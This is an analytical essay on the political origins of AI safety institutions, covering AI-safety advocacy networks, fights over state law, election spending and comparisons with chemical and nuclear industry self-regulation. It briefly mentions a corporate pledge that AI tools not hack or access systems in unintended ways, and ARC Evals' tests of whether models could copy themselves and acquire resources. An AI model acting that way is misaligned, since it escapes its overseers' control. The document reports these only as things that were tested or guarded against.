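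A fairly small community of researchers and donors had worried about frontier AI for years before most politicians had any view on it. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) traces many of this community's ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that the distant future should greatly influence what we do now.

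They examined four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another. For instance, a forecast on a forum might persuade a student that advanced AI is close, and a career adviser might then point her towards a research grant or a government job. As members spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas enter public debate from many places at once.

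Some advocates reached government. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. He had worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, a charity that studies how to make AI systems follow human intentions. Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying fellows to work on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, 2023). Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety work, which is financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

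The critics Bordelon cited complained that the network drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also suspected that its preferred rules would help leading developers, some of which had close ties to the funders. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, replied that the programme does not exist to pursue particular policies. Members of the community point out that they have often opposed the companies. For example, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that large developers fought in 2024.

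That reply addresses the charge of working for the companies better than the charge about priorities. Even a sincere network can choose which dangers officials hear about first, and the frontier frameworks' focus on biological weapons and loss of control looks a lot like this community's own priorities.

But a person can have access to a government office without influencing what it does. Ahmed and colleagues describe how a community produces and spreads its beliefs, but they don't trace a law or an institute to it. Showing influence would take evidence such as a member's draft that officials adopted over another proposal, or a comparison with countries where the community is weak. Japan, where the community is much smaller, opened a safety institute in February 2024. This suggests that a government can open an institute without such a network, though Japan may have been copying two governments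 that had such a network.

### The contest over state laws

In 2025 Congress considered a budget bill that would have pre-empted, or overridden, state AI laws with a ten-year moratorium. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress opposing the moratorium, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

Trump then pursued some of the same aims by executive order. His December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), told the Justice Department to form a team to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration found "onerous" would lose access to part of the money in a federal broadband programme. The order also called for a list of laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. California's SB 53, which requires disclosure, was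 an obvious candidate.

In Knight's terms, a breakdown in Congress leaves the state laws in place and no federal law. That outcome is acceptable to supporters of the state laws but not to companies that want a single lenient standard. The order tried to change this situation by threatening the states with lawsuits and the loss of funding.

Pressure against state AI laws may have worked in one state, Colorado, which replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements." But Colorado's governor had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and it dealt mostly with automated decisions about people,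 such as hiring, and hardly at all with frontier models. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite a trade association's request for a veto, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Meanwhile, the terms proposed in the House became more favourable to the states. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described a June draft from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would stop states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published a plan to turn this into a "floor", so that any state law more protective than the federal one would survive.

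She changed her terms about two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress. That win is the simpler explanation, though she may also have become more worried about AI over the summer. In June she needed a Republican co-author to make any progress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of November Obernolte had not accepted the changes and she was prepared to go on without him.

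The parties are not neatly divided over this. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told a panel on 1 December that even a three-year override would be too long, because "three years is a lifetime in AI." In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that the trade association's head still wanted a single national approach.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

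The White House accord of September 2026 came from a narrower bargain, between a president and six companies. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". They agreed, among other things, to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in Reuters, *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs*, 2026). By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

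The agreement served both sides because the president could show voters that he had acted and the companies took on no legal duty. Congress, the states and the people whom an AI accident might hurt took no part in the negotiations. Knight's theory predicts a soft agreement from negotiations limited to these two sides. The agreement still commits the companies to external auditors, which they might not have offered without outside pressure.

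On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Trump promised that it would consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). At its first meeting, later that month, the Force commissioned a report on cyberattacks, biological threats and control over models. It asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to set up ways to report incidents.

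In November, the Justice Department announced its own task force to work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists its targets as foreign states, international criminals and fraudsters who might compromise or misuse American AI, and does not include developers' own mistakes.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that these appointments treat model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His criticism is about the form institutions take, which is what the power explanation accounts for best. A president who controls the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, and who will soon face a hostile Congress, has good reason to put AI policy where Congress sees least of it. But cyberattacks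 and biological weapons are national security problems, so a president unconcerned about Congress might have chosen the same people.

### Money and votes in 2026

Two networks of political committees focused on AI spent heavily in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay" AI development. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules.

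News reports give very different totals for Leading the Future because they count different things.

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $140 million | Commitments that the group announced |
| $50.3 million | Receipts of the main committee, August to December 2025 |
| $76.0 million | Its receipts from its founding to 14 October 2026 |
| $52.2 million | All its payments over the same period |
| $47 million | The share of those payments that went to other committees |
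| $37.3 million | Spending by the whole network for or against particular candidates |

The $50.3 million figure comes from Leading the Future's filing with the Federal Election Commission, which also shows that the group had paid out $11.0 million by the end of 2025. The totals to October come from the Commission's summary, as described in Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). The last figure comes from a tracker run by Citation Needed, Molly White's newsletter on technology and politics. It covers independent expenditures, the American legal term for advertising and similar spending that a group does not coordinate with a candidate. Adding the main committee's payments to the network's advertising would count much of the same money twice.

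NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives a widely repeated figure of at least $54 million for Leading the Future's spending, but it is unclear exactly what this covers. It is much nearer to the main committee's total payments than to the network's advertising, so it may include transfers, or spending that the tracker leaves out. The article's figure for Public First, more than $63 million, is the group's own count. The $40 million or more that Anthropic gave to Public First's non-profit arm should not be added to that count, because Anthropic stipulated that the money could not go towards elections, as Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

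Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But a group can raise its win rate by backing people who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the cryptocurrency industry's main network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also backed many candidates in safe seats. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the two AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

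The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, the architect of the state's frontier AI law. Bores lost, even though Leading the Future spent only $8 million against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, call this hardly a win for Leading the Future, which had helped him.

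In the general election, Leading the Future spent the most supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts this spending at $4.8 million through two committees. In Florida, the group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship but came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

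In these cases, then, the money paid for advertising, and perhaps access, but didn't secure the policies the spenders wanted. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues, however, that such spending affects who can run for office and what they do once elected. A count of election winners would miss a legislator who dropped a bill because she had seen what happened to Bores. Blocking a law is also easier than passing one, so the spending could be worthwhile even if it only helped win over a few senators. Nobody has yet shown either effect for AI, though it is early to expect such evidence.

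Employees and voters had more visible influence. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested. They had no formal say over his donations, but researchers with offers from several rivals can easily leave, which gives them the kind of strength Knight's theory describes. Voters mattered even more. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good, and Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

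*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes anger over data centres, the huge buildings that house AI computers, as a major part of the backlash. Voters who oppose a nearby data centre have not thereby asked for frontier safety rules, such as audits of a company's tests for biological weapons. Advocates of frontier safety can still use these votes, which frighten the legislators they are trying to persuade.

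### Outcomes the account forbids

One objection is that power can explain any outcome after the fact. Proponents of the theory can attribute a win for the companies to the companies' strength, and a loss to opponents who were stronger than they looked. The theory adds nothing to a list of who won unless it rules out some outcomes.

To avoid this, we have to assess power before the outcome, by counting votes, vetoes, money, and what each side would be left with if talks failed. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium, even though Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress and wealthy parts of the industry wanted it. If power meant only money and party control, this defeat would contradict the theory. It fits the theory if governors and attorneys general also count as powerful, but we can count them only because they had declared their opposition before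 the vote.

The theory also predicts that an institution will change when its supporters lose power to people who dislike it and can easily alter it. If Trump had kept the American institute's old name, mandate, leadership and publications, that would have been strong evidence against the theory. The British institute can't be used to test this prediction, because Labour never disliked it.

The theory predicts that opponents of regulation in the next Congress will not give up their power to block bills without getting something in return. The Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a presidential veto, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, assuming every member voted and no Democrat defected. It would count against the power explanation, and in favour of harm control, if Republicans let a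 strict licensing law pass simply because tests had shown that a new model was dangerous, with no concessions, no threat to their seats and no change in their donors' wishes.

Moe's more specific version holds that a law passed against strong opposition cannot create a regulator with clear powers, secure funding and real independence from the president. It would be wrong about this case if the frontier AI bills now before Congress produced such a regulator while the White House and much of the industry still opposed them.

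One decision is hard for the power explanation to account for. Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, yet in June 2026 he signed his own order inviting developers to give the government early access to new models, even though his opponents had gained no federal office in between. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days of access, and the final order cut this to 30. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites a consultant, Craig McDonogh, who says Trump delayed signing after objections from the industry and from David Sacks.

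If McDonogh is right, bargaining explains why the government got 30 days instead of 90. It doesn't explain the ban on compulsory licensing, which was already in the May draft, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out. It also doesn't explain why an administration that had thrown out its predecessor's policy wanted early access at all, unless the administration was already worried about the November elections or the models themselves.

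## How such explanations have been tested in other industries

Trump's 2026 order on early access to AI models may help officials find a dangerous model before release, help developers avoid a stricter law, and help the president, whose party faces an election. Even if it does all three, we can't infer from these benefits why he signed it. Researchers have had the same difficulty with safety programmes in older industries, where the records are longer and the data are better.

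### From usefulness to explanation

Like Elster, the sociologist Mark Granovetter objected to explaining an institution by a problem it might solve. He called such explanations "bad functionalism". Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), try to avoid this mistake by measuring the problem before and after the institution was created. They found few earlier studies that had done so. One examined hotel owners at Niagara Falls who agreed to limit development when it threatened the scenery. Their agreement protected the view, and nearby hotels became more likely to survive.

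Measurements like these can show that a problem came before an institution and eased afterward, but not that the institution was created because of the problem. Suppose burglaries rise in a town, the mayor opens a police station, and burglaries fall. The station was useful, but the mayor may have opened it only because a developer offered him a free building. To find out, we could check whether towns with as many burglaries but no free building also opened stations, or read what the mayor wrote to his staff at the time.

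The explanations of AI safety institutions can be tested with the same kinds of evidence, because they predict different things.

| Evidence | Growth-serving | Harm-control | Interest | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Institutions appear when further growth starts to depend on trust or permission | They appear when people discover a danger, even if nobody threatens to halt growth | They appear when a law, scandal or rival threatens profits | They appear when elections or campaigns change who can impose or block rules |
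| Variation between similar actors | Stricter where distrust or accidents would hold back growth most | Stricter where the danger is greater | Stricter where the companies shaping the rules gain more from them | Different where political strength differs, even if danger and profit are the same |
| Content of the rules | Safeguards that keep growth going | Safeguards against the worst harms, including harms the public can't see | Duties that the influential companies already meet, or that cost their rivals more | Compromises that reflect what each side could block |
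| Behaviour when costs rise | People drop safeguards that slow growth and promise no later gain | People keep safeguards for as long as the danger lasts | Companies drop safeguards that no longer pay | The outcome depends on the strength of those who bear the costs |
| Founders' documents | Plans that treat safety as a condition of expansion | Estimates of harm and of how to reduce it | Forecasts of sales, liability or new laws | Records of threats, votes and concessions |

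Timing is often the weakest of these tests, because a disaster can reveal a danger, frighten investors and strengthen campaigners at the same time. Comparing similar actors may help more. Jennifer Nash examined the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that associations had imposed codes on their members only in industries that citizens and officials thought untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe. This suggests that distrust matters, but people may distrust an industry because it is dangerous, so her finding fits both the harm-control explanation and the interest explanation.

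### Pollution and reputation in the chemical industry

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent to 14 per cent. In October 1989 the main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, started a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join.

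The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, covering matters such as pollution, worker safety and relations with neighbours. It required companies to reduce waste but did not specify by how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could have met that requirement by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

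King and Lenox tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. Their data came from the toxic emissions reports that Maxwell and colleagues also used, and covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996. Members tended to be large, so they owned about a third of the facilities.

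The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and compared the prediction with what the facility had reported. This way, a large factory didn't count as dirty just because it was large.

The study found no evidence that Responsible Care made its members improve faster. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a second analysis, which compared each company or facility with itself over time. But in that analysis, only companies that joined or left after 1990 provided information about the programme's effect, so it was not a strong test. It weakens the case that the programme made members worse, without showing that it made them better.

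Toxicity-adjusted emissions across the industry still fell by nearly half. They fell faster after 1990 than before, but only because non-members sped up their reductions. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, it did reduce pollution, but comparing members with non-members would not show this. Lenox gave a simpler explanation in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), crediting the industry's improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. This agrees with Maxwell and colleagues' finding that releases were lower in states with more members of conservation groups.

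The study has other limits. Members appeared dirtier than similar companies to begin with, but that may only be because they reported their emissions more carefully. The study also measured routine pollution, so it doesn't show whether members had fewer accidents.

Barnett and King examined another possible benefit of Responsible Care, which was whether it reduced the damage that one chemical company's accident did to the others. After an accident at one company, investors may sell shares in others because they expect stricter laws or more hostile customers. After Bhopal, insurers became reluctant to cover even chemical operations that posed no danger to the public.

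The researchers studied 735 companies with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. A newspaper search produced 359 possible accidents, and they kept 92 that had injured or killed someone and did not coincide with other important news about the company. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they compared the other companies' share prices over five days with the prices they would have expected given the movement of the whole market. For example, if a company's shares normally move by the same percentage as the market, and they fall by 0.5 per cent while the market rises by 1 per cent, the unexplained loss is 1.5 per cent.

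| Period | Average loss to other companies in the same branch of the industry |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal, 1980–1984 | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care, 1985–1989 | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began, 1990–2000 | Negligible |

For a company worth $10 billion, the loss in the middle period would be about $110 million after a single accident somewhere else.

Something other than Responsible Care might have caused the later fall in the damage that accidents did to other companies. Memories of Bhopal might have faded, or investors might have learned more about chemical companies from the newly public emissions reports. Barnett and King tested the first possibility and found that the number of days since Bhopal didn't explain the results. A more detailed result makes the second less likely. Before the programme began, an accident at a member of the trade association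 did more damage to other companies than an accident elsewhere, but afterwards this difference disappeared. The emissions reports covered non-members too, so they don't easily explain why the improvement came from accidents at companies in the programme.

Members got no more protection from other companies' accidents than non-members did. The programme therefore helped the whole industry, including companies that contributed nothing. This counts against a version of the interest explanation in which members use a safety programme to gain an advantage over rivals.

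Together, Barnett and King's study and King and Lenox's suggest that Responsible Care protected the industry's standing without making its members reduce pollution any faster. From the first study alone, we might think that investors worried less because members had become safer, and from the second alone, that the programme had failed. The programme held thousands of plant tours, spent millions of dollars on advertising and helped companies respond to accidents. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager said he had lost his earlier fears and valued the company's openness. These efforts could have reassured people about the next accident even if emissions hadn't changed.

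The two studies don't show that the programme was useless to the public. Telling neighbours about a hazard can help them escape it, and better emergency planning might save lives without affecting annual emissions.

They also don't show that companies created the programme to protect their share prices. Barnett and King say they are agnostic about whether the effects they measured drove the companies' behaviour, but the founders' own accounts give some evidence. Dave Buzelli, a vice president of Dow Chemical, recalled that companies learned from Bhopal that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt". This supports the interest explanation of the programme's emergence, although it is a recollection from years later and doesn't rule out a sincere concern for safety.

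It is harder to explain why members paid for a programme that also protected non-members. They may have done so partly because they had more to lose. King and Lenox found that members were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than other companies. Large members may also have pressed their suppliers to join, since chemical companies buy a lot from one another, but the evidence for this is mostly anecdotal.

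By 2002 the trade association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle. A writer for the trade magazine Chemical Processing was willing to suppose that Responsible Care had begun as a defence against "an avalanche of regulation", but still found its later compulsory audits remarkable. Evidence about how the programme began or performed in the 1990s is therefore not enough to explain why its later version lasted.

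### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. The companies that ran nuclear plants responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve how they all operated. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argues that the institute was surprisingly successful. He draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe appalling safety practices before the accident and a transformation afterwards.

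Rees took his title from the institute's founding chairman, who recalled realising that an event at any American nuclear plant would affect all the others. "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", he said. Buzelli described much the same motive, but Rees thinks the nuclear institute changed its members' behaviour, whereas King and Lenox couldn't find such a change in the chemical industry.

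King and Lenox suggest several reasons for the difference. The nuclear institute had fewer members, and government regulation limited competition between them. It could also rely on what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Responsible Care could shame a member but had no comparable threat.

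The type of harm may also affect whether companies with the same interest in their reputation control the harm or mostly manage public opinion. A serious reactor accident is almost impossible to hide or explain away, so the operators could protect their reputation only by preventing one. Few of a chemical company's neighbours can measure what it releases, so the company can reassure them while its emissions stay much the same.

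Rees's evidence is weaker than that of the chemical studies in one respect. He studied a single industry in depth, without a comparison group, while the commission was also trying to improve safety, so it is hard to know how much of any improvement came from the institute. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, also challenges the claim that the commission had become effective. Using the commission's own data, the group found that some "high priority" safety issues had remained open for nearly 20 years, since around the time of the accident or earlier. The finding casts doubt on how strictly the commission behind the institute did its job, though an unresolved issue does not necessarily make a plant dangerous.

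The nuclear case also fits poorly with a growth-serving explanation. If the institute survived because it allowed the industry to expand, we would expect some expansion. But as late as 2008, Barnett and King wrote that regulators had approved no new American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. A defender could reply that the institute kept existing plants open. That may be true, but it would mean the institute protected the industry's present size, and perhaps its profits, without helping it grow.

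### Tracing how certification began

In forestry and clothing, private organisations began certifying that companies met environmental or labour standards. A market explanation is that customers can't see how a forest was managed or how a factory treats its workers, so companies with good practices pay for independent inspections and use the certificates to win business. A political explanation is that campaigners forced companies to act while governments were unwilling or unable to impose binding rules.

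The sociologist Tim Bartley (2003), in *Certifying Forests and Factories*, tested these ideas by comparing the two industries. Both ended up with private certification despite having very different problems, so he looked for causes they shared. He examined the early history of each and the "roads not taken", meaning other forms of regulation that might have developed instead. He concluded that certification resulted from social movements' campaigns against particular companies and from the neo-liberal institutions of the time, which broadly favoured free trade and markets over binding state rules.

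Bartley chose two industries that both developed certification, so we can't use his comparison to learn how often the same conditions fail to produce it. For that, we would also need to study industries that faced similar campaigns but never adopted certification. The comparison is most useful for ruling out causes present in only one of the two industries, such as the threat to tropical forests.

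Historical evidence of this kind suits process tracing, which tests an explanation of a single case by looking for the evidence that each step should have left. It uses several kinds of test. Straw-in-the-wind evidence slightly favours an explanation. An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing doesn't prove much. Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports an explanation, but failing to find it weakens the explanation only slightly. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and rules out the others, but BetterEvaluation, a guide to evaluation methods, warns that such evidence is rarely available.

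Suppose we think an explanation is as likely to be true as false. If we would find a piece of evidence with probability *p* when the explanation is true and *q* when it is false, then after finding it, our confidence in the explanation should be *p*/(*p* + *q*).

| Test | *p* | *q* | Confidence if we find the evidence | Confidence if we don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
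| Hoop test | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 99% | 5% |

The political explanation of certification can be right only if campaigns against companies came before the certification schemes, since later campaigns couldn't have created them. Passing this hoop test gives the explanation only weak support, because companies might have set up certification for commercial reasons while activists were campaigning. The market explanation has its own hoop test, which is that companies must at least have expected a certificate to win or keep customers.

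Evidence that companies feared losing sales wouldn't show which of the two explanations is right, because campaigners often threaten sales. Barnett and King note that activists targeted companies such as Nike and Starbucks even though working conditions at their suppliers were no worse than at their rivals' suppliers. A company in that position may want certification because of its customers, but the campaign made those customers care about working conditions.

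A smoking gun for the market explanation would be a memo, written before any campaign, in which a furniture retailer proposed certification as a way to attract buyers. Austria provides something close to a smoking gun for the political explanation. In 1992 it passed a law requiring labels on tropical timber. Malaysia and Indonesia objected that this violated trade rules, and Austria gave up the compulsory labels. It then helped fund the Forest Stewardship Council, a private certification body that began work in 1993. This sequence would be unlikely if private certification had simply grown out of companies' search for customers. It shows how trade rules pushed one government from public regulation towards a private scheme, but it doesn't explain why timber companies joined.

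Evidence about why an institution emerged may also be of little help in explaining why it lasts. Bartley noted in 2004 that the World Bank had recently endorsed forest certification, whose future had been in doubt only a few years earlier. The endorsement came too late to explain why certification began, but it could help explain why certification lasted.

### Which conditions hold for AI

Most outsiders can't inspect an AI developer's tests, so AI developers probably share a reputation, as chemical companies and nuclear operators do. Barnett and King cite research on risk suggesting that an accident causes more alarm when the technology is unfamiliar. People understand trains, so a train crash may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families and friends, but a small accident in a genetics laboratory may seem to warn of a catastrophe. People are likely to react to an AI accident more as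 they would to the laboratory accident.

AI also lacks other conditions for this kind of study. King and Lenox had annual emissions figures for thousands of factories, and they thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable measure. The harms that frontier frameworks mainly address are rare or have not happened yet, so a year without a catastrophe is poor evidence that a framework works. Most leading developers now have a framework, so there are few similar companies without one to compare them with.

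A study of share prices would be difficult too, because there are about a dozen frontier developers, and several belong to large companies whose share prices depend on many other things. Barnett and King had 735 companies and 92 accidents, and their analysis still explained only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in share prices.

The founders of Responsible Care and the nuclear institute acted after well-known disasters, but the first frontier frameworks appeared before any AI accident on that scale. Barnett and King's explanation centers on the growth of a shared risk after a crisis, which can't explain those frameworks unless expected crises have a similar effect.

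AI also has only some of the features that may have made the nuclear institute effective. It has few leading developers, but they compete intensely, and no American AI regulator has the nuclear commission's clear authority to shut down an operation. King adds in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes tend to have impartial checks on compliance and a way to revise their rules. AI companies often revise their frameworks, but outside checks are only beginning.

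Bartley's conditions fit AI more closely in some ways. Advocates have pressured AI companies, and the federal government has generally preferred voluntary arrangements to binding rules. But several American states have passed binding laws, so AI developers don't face the choice between private regulation and none that his account might suggest.

Process tracing is probably the most practical of these methods for AI, because it relies on dated drafts, messages and meeting records, preferably ones not written for the public, rather than on hundreds of companies or accidents. Researchers can still interview many of the people who wrote the first frameworks and laws, but the companies control most of the private records. For now, much of the available evidence will provide hoop tests, which can rule out a bad explanation more easily than confirm a good one.

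## Did the institutions arise when capabilities grew or when politics allowed it?

Six of the fifteen institutions on record from 2023 to 2026 were founded in the second half of 2023. AI models had improved greatly not long before, but politicians had also just started paying attention to them. Comparing the founding dates with measures of AI capability gives only limited evidence about which mattered more, so we also have to look at how particular institutions came about.

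### The founding dates and the capability measures

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. The research organisation Epoch AI combines models' results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led this index for about a year, longer than any model since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead then changed hands 17 times, with models staying at the top for a median of about seven weeks.

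| Period | Models | Politics | New institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | – | None |
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 takes the lead | UK white paper on AI regulation | None |
| Jul–Aug 2023 | GPT-4 still leads | White House obtains promises from companies | White House commitments; China's Interim Measures |
| Sep–Oct 2023 | GPT-4 still leads | UK asks companies for their safety policies | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
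| Nov–Dec 2023 | GPT-4 still leads | Bletchley summit | British and American institutes; OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
| Feb–May 2024 | Claude 3 Opus overtakes GPT-4 | Seoul summit | Google DeepMind's framework; Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | Top score rising since February 2024 | Paris summit | At least seven more company frameworks |

All six institutions of late 2023 appeared while the top score was flat. Only two of the fifteen appeared in 2024, when the score began to rise again. If each measured advance soon produced new institutions, we would expect roughly the opposite.

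The timing doesn't rule out capability growth as a cause, though. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was a large advance, and setting up a government office or writing a company policy takes months, so we would expect a response in about the second half of that year. Other companies were also catching up with GPT-4 during 2023, which the top score doesn't show.

A second measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates that the time horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year. Steady growth doesn't explain why an institution was founded at one date rather than another, unless a particular level of capability matters. The figures for 2023 are also uncertain. When METR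 changed its tasks and testing software, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent.

Neither measure existed in 2023, so people were reacting to what they saw models do, and many of them first saw it in ChatGPT. OpenAI had built ChatGPT on a model that finished training in early 2022, so much of the capability existed for most of a year before the public noticed. That suggests attention mattered. But GPT-4 followed less than four months after ChatGPT, before governments had done much in response, so we can't tell what the attention alone would have led to.

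Britain is a somewhat better case. Two weeks after GPT-4's release, the government published a white paper that took what the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* later called a "pro-innovation approach". By November it had hosted a summit on frontier AI and opened the first state testing institute, although no model had overtaken GPT-4 since. Ministers had changed their minds about what AI required, or about what the public wanted done. But civil servants had presumably drafted most of the white paper before they saw GPT-4, so part of the change may be a delayed reaction to the model.

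### Six institutions are too few

If each of the six institutions of late 2023 had been equally likely to appear in any of the 16 half-years from 2019 to 2026, the chance of all six appearing in the same half-year would be about one in a million. This looks like very strong evidence of a common cause.

But the six were not independent. Britain and the United States both announced their institutes around the Bletchley summit, and OpenAI wrote its framework after Anthropic had published one. If only two of the decisions were independent and the others followed from them, the chance of a coincidence is one in 16. We also chose this half-year because we had already noticed the cluster in it, so even one in 16 understates the chance of a coincidence.

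ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first political reactions came before nearly all of the institutions, so the capability and political explanations predict the same dates. In process-tracing terms, *p* and *q*, the probabilities of the evidence under each explanation, are about equal, so the evidence hardly changes our confidence in either. Adding more institutions wouldn't help much if they all dated from the same months.

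GPT-3 helps separate the effect of capability from that of attention, because it was a large advance in 2020 that few people outside the field noticed. No frontier safety institution followed, which counts against the idea that growth in capability is enough to produce one. The case is still consistent with the harm-control explanation, because GPT-3 could do very little harm of the kind these institutions address.

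### Who proposed the first framework

The idea behind Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came from outside the company. ARC Evals, a team at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center that later became METR, tested whether models could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. When Anthropic announced its policy, it credited the team with "originating and spearheading" the general framework. Dario Amodei added the system of safety levels, modelled on those that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs.

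The team explained its idea in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a week after Anthropic's policy took effect. The post credits Christiano with much of the content and design, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, describes a larger role in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writing that he worked with METR to "develop and pitch the basic idea".

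Critics of the AI safety community have usually lacked evidence like this, which links particular advocates to a particular institution. But it shows less about the advocates' power than it might seem to, because many of Anthropic's leaders already shared their worries and were probably the easiest people in the industry to persuade.

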